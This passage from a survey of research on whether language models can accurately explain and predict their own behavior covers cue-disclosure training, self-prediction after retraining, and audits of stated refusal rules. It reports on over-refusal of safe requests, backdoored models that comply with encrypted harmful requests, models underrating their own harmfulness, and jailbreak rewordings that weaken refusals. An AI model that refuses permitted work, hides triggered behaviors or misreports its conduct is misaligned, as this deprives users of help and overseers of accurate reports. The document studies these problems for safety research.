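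Training in one style also improved the others on the same task. For example, the model that had only learned to name words got better at masking and replacing them. This is a fairly small step, because all three styles depend on knowing which word matters. After training on tweets, the model's successful explanations often named words such as "not" and "hate" for tweets, but "Iraq" and "Google" for news, so it didn't simply reuse a memorized list of words.

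The pass rate has the same weakness that Chrysostomou and Aletras found in their scores. An explanation passes whenever the answer changes, so a model whose answers have become easier to change will score higher even if its explanations are no better. The main results compare the trained models with untrained models and models trained on correct labels, but not with random masking, so this effect could account for part of the gain.

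### Training a model to disclose cues

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained whole chains of thought. They wanted the reasoning to reveal when a cue, a piece of text added to the prompt, had changed the model's answer. Their method turns the prediction test into a training signal:

1. The researchers add a cue to a multiple-choice question with two options. For example, the cue may say that Stanford professor Robert Sapolsky thinks the answer is B. The counterfactual is the same question without the cue.
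2. The model answers both versions and writes out its reasoning.
3. Another language model, the simulator, reads the model's reasoning and answer for the version with the cue, and predicts its answer to the version without it. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state openly whether the cue changed the answer. The copy can see both answers, and it gets up to ten attempts to produce a text from which the simulator predicts correctly.
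5. Training makes the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely. Cases count for more if reading the original reasoning changed whether the simulator was right.

The researchers repeat the cycle for up to six rounds. The training rewards the model for disclosing a cue's influence, not for resisting it. In one example, Qwen3-235B had to say why a man who started a fire in a restaurant was guilty of arson. Before training, it presented the professor's answer as the best legal one. After training, it argued for the other answer but gave the professor's, writing that it would "defer to his judgment."

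To score the simulator, Hase and Potts use two rates. Recall is the share of answers changed by a cue that the simulator identifies as such. Specificity is the share of the remaining answers for which it correctly reports no influence. The overall score is their geometric mean:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Plain accuracy would be misleading because cues usually have no effect. The six cues reserved for testing changed the answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 16% of the time, so a simulator that always predicted no change would be right about 84% of the time. Its G-mean would be zero, however, because its recall would be zero. A simulator that always predicted a change would also have a G-mean of zero, because its specificity would be zero.

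### Results from near to far

The table orders the main successes by how much the test differed from the training.

| What was new in the test | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only (sentence pairs) | gpt-oss-120b | recall 12% | recall 87% |
| Questions and cues | Qwen3-235B | G-mean 35% | G-mean 70% |
| Dataset (science questions) | gpt-oss-20b | G-mean 55% | G-mean 90% |
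| Dataset (everyday ethics) | gpt-oss-20b | G-mean 36% | G-mean 64% |
| Dataset (medical exams) | gpt-oss-20b | G-mean 25% | G-mean 72% |

The models differ between rows, so the table doesn't show how quickly the benefit fades with distance. On the sentence pairs, the simulator wrongly flagged a cue less than 3% of the time. A simulator given only the answers did no better after training, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

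The reserved cues were quite different from those used in training, which included fake answer keys and the opinions of professors. In one, a user would lose their job unless they got an explanation for a given answer. In another, the answer came from a Ouija board. On these cues, gpt-oss-120b reached a G-mean of 81% after training with rewritten reasoning, but only about 67% after reinforcement learning alone, which rewards the more faithful of the model's own attempts. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words on average, while rewriting hardly changed its length. When a cue has changed the answer, each rewritten text begins with an argument for the answer the model would give without the cue, then identifies the cue and states that the answer has switched because of it. This pattern fits almost any cue, which may be why training with rewritten reasoning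 transferred better.

Testing on new subjects did little harm either. The G-mean rose by 28 to 47 points on the three unseen datasets, compared with 28 points on the training dataset. A cue looks much the same in a medical question as in an ethical one, so a new subject may be only a mild shift for this skill.

Describing the simulation test in Qwen3-235B's instructions raised its G-mean by about 11 points, compared with about 36 points from training. The model could therefore disclose some of the cues' influence without training, but far from all of it.

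The training may have changed how the model makes decisions, not only how it reports them. A model that has learned to work out its own answer and then say it is switching to another may now reach its answers that way. Hase and Potts chose the training weights so that cues changed answers about as often as before, but the process behind the answers could still have changed. Users can benefit from the trained model's reasoning either way, but that reasoning is weak evidence about how the original model made its decisions.

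### Cues that argue against an answer

All the cues so far recommend an answer. Hase and Potts also trained Qwen3-235B on four cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment that marks an option as incorrect or a professor who rejects it. The G-mean on these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, while on cues recommending an answer it rose from 34% to 72%.

According to the paper's appendix, the researchers trained and tested the model on the same four cues, so only the questions were new. The abstract says that the improvements "do not generalize" to such cues, which wrongly suggests that the model had never seen them. This test was closer to the training than the one with the Ouija board, yet the training barely helped. How similar two sets of cases seem to a person is therefore a poor guide to whether an improvement will carry over.

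With only two options, "not A" and "B" recommend the same answer. The two types of cue also had similar effects, changing 18% of answers when they argued against an option and 22% when they recommended one. The difficulty therefore seems to come from the negative wording. Hase and Potts cite earlier work in which language models handled negation badly, but they don't have a definite explanation.

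The results make some explanations of the failure less likely. The simulator could evidently interpret accurate reasoning that contained negations, since the model reached perfect scores on the training questions. The rewriting step also appeared to work. The model probably failed to learn how to recognize, on a new question, whether the negative cue had made a difference. This is a guess, because nobody has shown which part of the process failed.

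The gap would matter in practice because many instructions tell a model what not to do. For example, a company might tell its shopping assistant not to recommend a competitor's product. The assistant could pass a test of whether it discloses what influences it, if the test used only positive cues, and still never mention this instruction in its reasoning.

### Changes that the model cannot anticipate

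Hase and Potts also applied their method to more general counterfactuals, in which a language model writes a related question, for instance by asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely one. They kept only questions on which the simulator would have disagreed with the model's answer, so the simulator had to learn something from the reasoning to predict that answer.

The gains were much smaller. On sentence pairs, a simulator that saw the model's reasoning was more accurate than one that saw only the answer, by 1.5 points before training and 2.4 points after. On questions about justice, the benefit rose from 1.5 to 3 points. In two other sets, the simulator's accuracy rose because the model's answers became more consistent, not because its reasoning became more informative. Accuracy did not rise on the general-knowledge questions where cue training had worked well. The researchers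 trained separate models for cues and for general counterfactuals, and saw no transfer between the two.

Another experiment, which moved the cue from the original question to the counterfactual, suggests why. The model had to say in advance how it would react to a cue it had not yet seen, so in the test it could only guess which cue to discuss. If it explained that it would ignore a comment marking the right answer, but the counterfactual contained a professor's opinion instead, the explanation was useless for that case even if it was true.

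It's fairly clear what the reasoning should mention when a cue is already in the prompt, but if the next case could differ in any way, no explanation of reasonable length can cover every feature that might matter. Someone who relies on an old explanation in a new situation usually faces this second problem, and more training on a fixed set of cues would not solve it. Hase and Potts suggest that faithfulness training may need widely varied data to cover the important settings.

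They also acknowledge that their cues are somewhat artificial and don't represent any specific danger. Because every question had two fixed options, the results don't show whether the trained models would disclose what influenced a long written answer. The training also rewarded disclosure, so the experiments can't show what would happen if disclosure disadvantaged the model.

### From one measure of faithfulness to another

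An improvement on one measure of faithfulness may also fail to carry over to another. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a framework called FaithMATE. They generated several chains of thought for each question, scored them with one measure, and trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring one or to prefer it to the lowest. Then they checked its scores on the other measures. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on logic.

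Four of the measures alter the written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with meaningless symbols, or paraphrasing it. An answer that depends on the reasoning should change in the first three cases but not when the reasoning is paraphrased. For another measure, the researchers make the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning and check whether its answer changes.

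Training on one of the four text-based measures raised another of them in 45 of 72 combinations on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. If training had no systematic effect on the other measures, about half the combinations should show an increase. When the researchers trained models to respond to inserted mistakes, the paraphrasing score fell in 8 of 12 cases. These two measures probably conflict because the mistake test rewards sensitivity to changes in the text, while the paraphrase test rewards stability.

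Training on the unlearning measure carried over to other measures more reliably. Scores on measures that don't alter the model rose in 24 of 30 combinations on the science questions and in 23 of 25 on the logic questions, where the researchers left out one unstable training setup. Sun and colleagues conclude that the unlearning measure is the better training target for broad improvement. But these counts include increases of any size, and most were small. Across all measures, the average gain was 0.020 with the more effective training method and 0.013 with the other, on scales with a maximum of 1.

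Doi and colleagues found transfer between three styles that share one criterion, whether the answer changes after an edit to the input. The measures in FaithMATE, by contrast, reward different properties. Sun and colleagues left out tests with inserted hints because the results depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the gains of Hase and Potts would appear on other measures. Developers who report that training made a model "more faithful" need to name the test they used.

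### Training a model to explain its internal computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what happens inside a model. The training data consisted of patterns in the model's internal activity, called features, that researchers had already labeled with other tools. One feature might be active when the text mentions cities. The trained explainer model receives a feature and describes the text that activates it. To score a description, the researchers use it to predict where in a text the feature will be active, then calculate the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

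The explainers were tested on features kept out of training and on two new types of input: the model's complete internal state at a given word, and the difference between its states for two slightly different sentences. The table shows how well each explainer described Llama-3.1-8B, as correlations multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | Held-out features | Complete states | Differences between states |
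|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

On held-out features, Qwen3-8B seemed to explain Llama almost as well as Llama explained itself. On the unfamiliar inputs, Qwen did worse than a method that looked up the most similar feature in the training data. Testing only on held-out features would not have revealed this weakness. The result also supports the idea that models can have an advantage in explaining themselves, although Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, did equally well. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to similar internal activity, so a model doesn't have to be identical to the one it explains.

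The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. The trained model predicted the exact outcome 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model with the same training and 8.9% for the untrained Qwen3-8B. The hint had changed the answer in about two thirds of the test questions, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. The hints had the same wording in training and testing, so this experiment shows transfer to new questions, not to new cues.

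In all these experiments, the researchers trained a copy of the model to explain the original, which stayed fixed. Li and colleagues therefore call this self-explanation only in a loose sense. The trained copy of Qwen3-8B predicts what the original would answer without the hint, but training may have changed the copy's own answers.

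## Experiments in which the model changes after its explanations are learned

Training a model to explain itself can change its answers, and so can any later training, such as training meant to make it friendlier. Explanations that the model learned from its earlier behavior may then be out of date.

A model that has only memorized facts about how it used to answer will keep describing its old behavior after it changes. If it has instead learned to work out its current answer and report on that, its explanations should change with its behavior. Researchers can tell which it has learned by checking cases where the old and new behavior differ.

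### An early test with changed behavior

Binder and colleagues ran such a test in 2024. They trained GPT-4o on 30,000 questions about properties of its own responses, such as the second character. On datasets kept out of training, its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They then changed its behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any further questions about itself. If the old GPT-4o would continue a list of countries with "Somalia" and the new one with "China", the new model should predict "h" instead of "o" when asked for the second character of its answer.

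On questions where the model's behavior had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. The predictions had partly adjusted to the change even though nobody had updated them, but almost two thirds were wrong about the new behavior.

Models also predicted their own answers better than other models did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, reached only 31.8%. This advantage disappeared on a more practical question, whether Llama would change its answer when a user objected. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 76.5% of the time. Models also failed to predict properties of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally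 simulating its answer and then identifying the property, which could work for a single word but not for a whole review.

### Training on old explanations

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied the same problem in explanations of why a model gives an answer. As in the hint experiment by Li and colleagues, they trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt were removed. The training labels came from the original model's answers with and without that part, and stayed fixed as the model changed.

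Training minimized the sum of two terms:

loss = average of −log p(label) + λ × average of KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

The first term is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The second penalizes behavioral drift, with weight λ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved. If the original model chose A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the current model chooses each half the time, the divergence is about 0.19. If the probabilities haven't changed, it is zero. The penalty reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it, so some answers to new questions still differ from the original model's.

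Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with the line "Hint: A". The original model answers A with the hint and B without it, so the correct explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. After training, the model answers B with or without the hint, so the correct explanation is now that removing the hint would not change the answer. A model that had only learned to imitate the old labels would still give the old explanation.

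On new hint questions, the trained model's explanations matched its current behavior about 88% of the time and the original model's behavior 78.5% of the time. The difference comes entirely from cases where the correct explanation differs between the two models. The table shows how often the trained model's explanations matched its current behavior in those cases.

| Task | Part of the prompt that the question imagines removed | Resolved in favor of current behavior |
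|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | A suggested answer | 79% |
| Moral judgments of stories from Reddit | The instruction that frames the story | 82% |
| Refusals | The user's stated role, such as a health teacher | 63% |

Guo and colleagues call this effect introspective coupling. They found it in four other models, with up to 32 billion parameters. It was weakest for refusals, where the model has to predict a property of a whole written response instead of a single choice.

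To check whether the new behavior was just easier to explain, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on labels from the changed model. The copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time, about ten percentage points less often than the changed model explained itself. This result is stronger than Binder and colleagues' result for objections from users, where an outside model did just as well as the model itself.

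### How close the labels must stay to the behavior

Without the penalty, the explanations instead fitted the original model better than the current one. The model had also drifted much further: during training on the hint task, its answers with and without the hint both matched the original's about 54% of the time, compared with 86% with the penalty. Guo and colleagues suspected that the labels have to remain mostly true of the model while it learns from them, because otherwise it can predict them better by learning the old pattern than by working out its own answer.

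They tested this by writing new labels at every training step. A chosen share of the labels described the model's current behavior, and the rest were deliberately wrong. Coupling held when 70% of the labels were right. At 60%, the explanations described neither the old nor the current behavior well. The model was about equally similar to its original version in both conditions, so that similarity could not explain the difference.

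The 70% threshold probably doesn't apply generally. Wrong labels did little harm at the usual learning rate, so this experiment used a rate five times as high, which made each training step change the model more. In another experiment, the researchers took all the labels from a Llama model, whose explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Qwen still described its own behavior better than Llama's, though its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The results at higher learning rates were also evidence against the hypothesis, because the model drifted further from the source of its labels, yet its advantage in describing its current behavior grew. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their account of when coupling appears is incomplete.

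### Behavior learned from other training

In practice, most changes in a model's behavior come from training for other purposes. To imitate this, the researchers made up multiple-choice questions about things that don't exist, such as the "Lomar schema for cataloging pseudoalloy microphases". They trained the model to answer some of these questions, without showing it explanations for them, while it learned to explain its answers to ordinary hint questions.

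The model's explanations were correct for 90.5% of the invented questions whose answers it had learned, and for 79.8% of a separate set it had never seen. The second figure is better evidence, because on the first set the model could recall the answer it had been taught. On the unseen questions the model followed the hint, so it had to predict which of four meaningless options it would have picked without the hint. A model with the same explanation training but no invented questions predicted these answers only at chance.

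Coupling also persisted through four kinds of additional training that were more realistic, including one on warm, empathetic replies, which tends to make models more sycophantic, and one on blunt refusals. In each case the model explained its new behavior better than its original behavior, and better than a model that had received only the explanation training. A developer might therefore notice an unintended change by asking the model about its behavior, without preparing new explanations after every round of training.

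### What happens inside the model

If the model works out its answer in order to explain it, the same internal activity should influence both. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another. They paired two questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to only one of them. Then they copied activity from the first run into the second, one layer and one word position at a time, and measured the effect:

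effect = (score after patching − score of second run) / (score of first run − score of second run)

The score measures the model's preference for one output over another. An effect of 0 means the copied activity made no difference, and 1 means it fully reproduced the first run's output. The researchers calculated the effect separately for the answer and the explanation. Across all positions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.527 in the model trained without it, and about 0.20 in the original model.

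The result shows that the answer and the explanation depend on activity in the same places, but not that they come from the same computation. Both prompts contain the same question, so disturbing how the model reads it could affect both outputs. The test also used the answer given with the hint, while the explanation has to state the answer without it. When the researchers repeated the test with the answer given without the hint, the effects were smaller and correlated in only one of the two patching directions, an asymmetry for which they have no explanation.

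The correlation also does not show that the model observes its own thinking. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that introspection requires information unavailable to outsiders, but that having such information is not sufficient. A model that classifies the sentiment of a text also uses its internal activity, and nobody concludes that it is examining itself. They point out that the results of Binder and colleagues are compatible with a model that only simulates its own answer. Guo and colleagues do not claim that their models are aware of their thinking. Simulation may be good enough for predicting a model's behavior, but it would probably fail on long responses and long tasks.

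### The limits of these experiments

Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single task, and every question named the part of the prompt that might matter. The model never had to identify on its own what had influenced it, a harder skill that Counterfactual Simulation Training is meant to teach. A user who doesn't suspect that a stated role affects refusals wouldn't think to ask about it.

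The method also requires behavior that varies. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request whatever role the user claims, almost all the labels are the same and the model learns to repeat them. This happened in part of the refusal data, where stating a role very rarely caused one of the two possible changes, from answering to refusing or from refusing to answering. The trained model never learned to report that change. Average accuracy can therefore be high even when the model never reports one type of change.

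### Models that describe their former selves

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) found that models whose safety training had been undone still mostly rated themselves as likely to refuse harmful requests. Several differences could reconcile this result with introspective coupling.

The explanation training may matter. Before it, Qwen3-8B explained its behavior correctly only 14 to 18% of the time, even with examples in the prompt, so it had hardly any self-knowledge to keep up to date. The penalty may also matter, since anyone who removes safety training wants the behavior to change. A model's estimate of its refusals may also have been inaccurate even before anyone modified the model.

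The questions also differ, because Guo and colleagues asked about one prompt at a time, whereas a self-rating summarizes behavior across many situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) show that a model can get better at questions about single prompts without getting better at describing its general behavior. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict properties of its response to a given prompt, and its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation between its general self-descriptions and its measured behavior rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model computes its response to a single prompt while reading it but never computes its overall refusal rate, so training can only teach it that rate as a fact.

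What a model learns about its own behavior can become outdated. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behavior, the training also changed that behavior. Llama changed the most, and afterwards it partly described its earlier behavior. Models also estimated their own rates of harmful behavior to be about 15 points lower than those of AI agents in general.

The location of the change in the network may also matter. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that when training altered all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, the model could not accurately describe the preferences it had acquired. It did much better when training altered only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Nobody has shown that this explains the self-ratings after safety training is undone. A direct test would be to remove the safety training from a model trained by Guo and colleagues' method, then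 ask it about both individual requests and its general tendencies.

### Awareness of learned and conditional behaviors

Some models do report a change in their behavior without any explanation training. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples that showed a behavior without describing it. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to make risky choices then described itself as "risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on insecure code that could state, "The code I write is insecure".

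Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, found that even general self-ratings can change when a model's behavior does. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models broadly harmful, and then on the correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own harmfulness was 0.62 after the first round and 0.14 after the second. Their measured harmfulness fell less, from 0.71 to 0.43, and the two smaller models remained especially harmful. The scales aren't fully comparable, because measured harmfulness counted only the worst of ten responses to each prompt. Still, a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the second round of training more successful than it was. The wrong answers may also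 have changed how the models talk about everything, including themselves, in which case the ratings were another effect of the training rather than a report on it.

Conditional behaviors are harder to report, because the model behaves normally until some condition is met. The extreme case is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a trigger sets off. Vaugrante and colleagues cite Betley and colleagues for the idea that a self-aware model might disclose a backdoor. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to make such disclosures. They took hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and gave them known behaviors, such as introducing errors only when asked to fix spelling. Then they trained a single small add-on, called an adapter, that makes each copy describe its own behavior. They can attach the same adapter to a copy that acquires a new behavior later.

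In one test, the model's new behavior was to praise the work of Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally, and in another it was to cheat on impossible programming problems. Neither model admitted its behavior without an adapter. With an adapter, they reported it in 22% and 26% of responses, respectively. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the researchers trained the adapter on a model that already had the behavior. Adapters may therefore be better at revealing changes in a model's behavior than at describing behavior it already had.

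Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that comply with harmful requests only if the requests are encrypted. Another model used the adapter's answers to make five guesses about the hidden behavior, and in 57.8% of runs one of them was right. But the adapter never mentioned the encryption, so an auditor would have learned that the model complies with harmful requests, but not under what condition.

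## Audits of stated refusal rules against reworded and borderline requests

A stated refusal policy covers a whole class of requests, most of which nobody has tried on the model, so relying on the policy nearly always involves some distribution shift. Mittal tested such policies against harmful requests in plain and reworded form. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether a model can predict its response to a single request it has just read, which is an easier task.

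### How the audit works

Mittal questioned GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model o4-mini about 45 categories of harm, such as threats and copyright infringement. For each category, each model answered five questions: what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether the framing of a request matters, and how it would state its policy in one sentence. Mittal told the models to give "concrete, testable criteria" and warned them that a test of their actual responses would follow.

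A judge model then classifies each answer as an absolute, conditional or adaptive rule. It labels answers that are too vague to test, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't share that", as opaque and sets them aside.

The same model receives test requests in fresh conversations that don't mention its rules. The harmful requests come from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024). In the version used here, each category has ten plain requests and twenty rewordings of each. The rewordings change the style, add persuasive arguments, translate the request or encode it. Two other collections, XSTest and OR-Bench, consist mostly of harmless requests that look dangerous. A program searches each reply for 48 English refusal phrases. If it finds none, the reply counts as compliance unless it is very short. The judge model reads long replies that contain one of the phrases.

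The consistency score for a category is

score = requests on which the model did what its rule implies / requests for which the rule implies anything

GPT-4.1 stated that it refuses every request for threats and intimidation. It refused 72 of the 207 requests scored in that category, for a score of 0.35. A model's overall score is the average over its categories.

| Model | Absolute rules (of 45) | Opaque answers | Consistency score | Refused, plain | Refused, reworded | Refused, OR-Bench |
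|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% | 30% |

The four models' stated rules were of the same type in only five categories, and GPT-4.1's rules were adaptive in 32. Behavior differed even when the stated rules were identical. In a category about harm to animals, all four models' stated rule was to refuse every request, but their scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.72.

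### Why the score is mostly a refusal rate

All three types of testable rule imply that the model will refuse every request in SORRY-Bench, because Mittal treats these requests as having no legitimate purpose. The score is therefore close to a plain refusal rate. An observer who ignored the rules and always guessed "refuse" would make the same predictions, so the audit can't show that a model's rules help predict which harmful requests it refuses.

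A model can also raise its score by refusing everything, and o4-mini came close to doing so. It refused all of OR-Bench and 76% of XSTest. Only 200 of the 450 XSTest requests are unsafe, so it must have refused more than half of the safe ones. Some of these refusals came from the content filter on Microsoft's Azure service, where Mittal ran the models. The filter blocked some requests before o4-mini could answer, and Mittal counted each block as a refusal.

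GPT-4.1's second-place score is high largely because some of its rules got an easier test. Its absolute rules were tested on about 200 requests per category, nearly all of them reworded, but its adaptive rules were apparently tested on only the ten plain ones. In the copyright category, for instance, it got a perfect score for refusing ten requests. Without adaptive rules, the scores are about 0.78 for o4-mini, 0.32 for GPT-4.1, 0.25 for DeepSeek and 0.21 for Llama. The order is the same, but GPT-4.1's lead over DeepSeek shrinks from 0.25 to 0.07. The line between conditional and adaptive rules is also unclear. Under the judge's instructions, sensitivity to a professional context is a sign of a conditional rule, but one of the published examples of an adaptive rule has this feature.

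Mittal's treatment of harmless requests is harder to understand. Mittal says a model with an absolute rule should refuse even the safe requests in XSTest, and counts answering one as a violation. Llama claimed absolute refusal in 36 categories but refused only 36% of XSTest, so it must have answered at least 88 safe requests. Yet all 14,072 reported violations come from SORRY-Bench and none from XSTest. The scoring most likely left out the safe requests. If so, the absence of XSTest violations is not evidence that the SORRY-Bench violations are genuine, although Mittal treats it as such.

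The judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, is one of the four models audited, although Mittal calls it external to them. This is less of a problem than it first appears, because a second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with it on 156 of the 180 rules, including 43 of DeepSeek's own 45. The score for o4-mini, the highest in the audit, is the least certain because most of the disagreements concerned that model. GPT-4o considered 13 of o4-mini's 20 absolute rules too vague to test.

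Some apparent violations may occur because the test requests don't match the policy the model was asked to state. Mittal asked for a policy on "Dangerous advice: animal poisoning", then tested it with requests about catching endangered fish and hunting tigers. A model can refuse all help with poisoning animals and still answer a question about fishing without breaking its rule. Mittal checked the match by hand, but only for the five categories with the lowest scores.

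Mittal acknowledges that the questionnaire may also push models into stating stricter rules than they otherwise would. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured gap between what a model states and what it does depends partly on the question format. The study had 24 models choose between pairs of values in the abstract, then compared the resulting rankings with the models' choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions. When models could also answer this way in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made so few definite choices.

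### How much rewording weakens refusals

The audit's most relevant result for distribution shift is the fall in refusals from plain to reworded requests, but the labeling probably exaggerates it. In one published example, GPT-4.1 complied in Chinese with a Chinese request for a tweet. The program correctly recorded compliance because it found no English refusal phrase, but it would have recorded a refusal in Chinese the same way. Encoded requests raise a similar problem. Xie and colleagues found that most models couldn't understand them and often replied with nonsense. The researchers count nonsense as a refusal because it doesn't help the user, whereas the keyword search would count it as compliance. Translations and encodings make up nine of the twenty rewordings, so errors on them could account for much of the fall.

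Xie and colleagues also compared several automatic methods with about 7,000 human labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, simple keyword matching scored 37 and a small language model trained for the task scored 81. Using the trained model as the judge, they found that rewording had a smaller effect than Mittal reports. Averaged over the twenty rewordings, compliance rose by about 17 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9 points for Llama-3-70B, while in Mittal's audit refusals fell by 37 to 52 points for the three models other than o4-mini. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B are older relatives of the models in the audit. On the eleven rewordings that stay in readable English, compliance rose by about 32 points for GPT-4o and 20 for Llama-3-70B. So rewording does weaken refusals, but probably by less than the audit suggests. However, an attacker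 would choose the most effective of the twenty rewordings, which raised GPT-4o's compliance from 30% to 95%.

Newer models vary a great deal. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with downloadable weights against eleven known types of jailbreak. On average, the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.1% to 18.7%. The rise was about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, which implies that it averaged close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. They may be robust, they may have misunderstood the altered requests, or they may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. In the last case, a stated rule that mentions only topics would predict too few refusals rather than too many. The automatic judges also tended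 to class safe replies as unsafe, which adds to the uncertainty. Maple and colleagues didn't ask the models about their rules, so the results describe only the models' actual policies.

### What survives of the audit

Some stated rules failed even on requests that hadn't been reworded. DeepSeek stated that it always refuses requests for religious proselytizing, then complied with all ten plain English ones, including a request for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Llama refused 56% of the 450 plain requests, so it answered about 198. Even if these included all 90 requests in the nine categories where it hadn't claimed absolute refusal, it must have answered at least 108 (30%) of the 360 it had said it would always refuse. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives at least 13%. Mismatched categories may explain some of these cases, but probably not all.

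For these two models, the stated rules were already inaccurate on ordinary requests, and rewording made them less accurate. o4-mini is the best candidate for a model whose stated rule holds on plain requests but fails on reworded ones. It refused 94% of the plain requests and 75% of the reworded ones, but the content filter and blanket refusal also affected its figures the most.

A model can break its stated refusal rule without causing harm. A Facebook post about Hinduism is harmless, and the mistake was claiming that the model would refuse to write it. The models' claims were least accurate on topics where refusing is often unnecessary, such as religious proselytizing and financial advice, and relatively accurate on sexual violence and child exploitation.

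A model's stated refusal rule may reflect a general idea of what AI assistants refuse more than it describes that particular model. In nine other behavioral evaluations, Blandfort and Pawar found almost no correlation (0.04) between a model's behavior and its predictions from an abstract description of the situation. Showing the model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Asking it what "capable AI agents in general" would do with the same questions predicted its behavior at least as well (0.28). If refusals follow the same pattern, a model should predict its own refusals better when it can see the request, though not necessarily because of self-knowledge.

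### Predicting the response to one request

Gondil showed the models the actual requests, 300 in all, on ten topics such as weapons, fraud and hate speech. They covered five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and each came in three wordings. None was a jailbreak. The model read one wording and predicted whether it would refuse, giving its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same text in a fresh conversation, and an automated classifier labeled its response, counting partial refusals as refusals.

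The share of correct predictions depends on two things: how well a model can tell the requests it will refuse from those it will answer, and how readily it predicts a refusal. Gondil separates them with signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception. The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. Then

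d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. The sensitivity d′ is 0 for a model that can't distinguish the two kinds of request, and rises as the model distinguishes them better. A negative c means the model is biased toward predicting refusals.

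Suppose two models each refuse 100 requests and answer 100. The first predicts 90 of its refusals and has 10 false alarms, so d′ = 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, c = 0, and 90% of its predictions are right. The second predicts 98 of its refusals but has 30 false alarms, so d′ is almost the same (2.05 + 0.52 = 2.57), but c is about −0.76 and only 84% of its predictions are right. The second model distinguishes requests it will refuse from those it will answer just as well as the first, but it predicts refusal too often.

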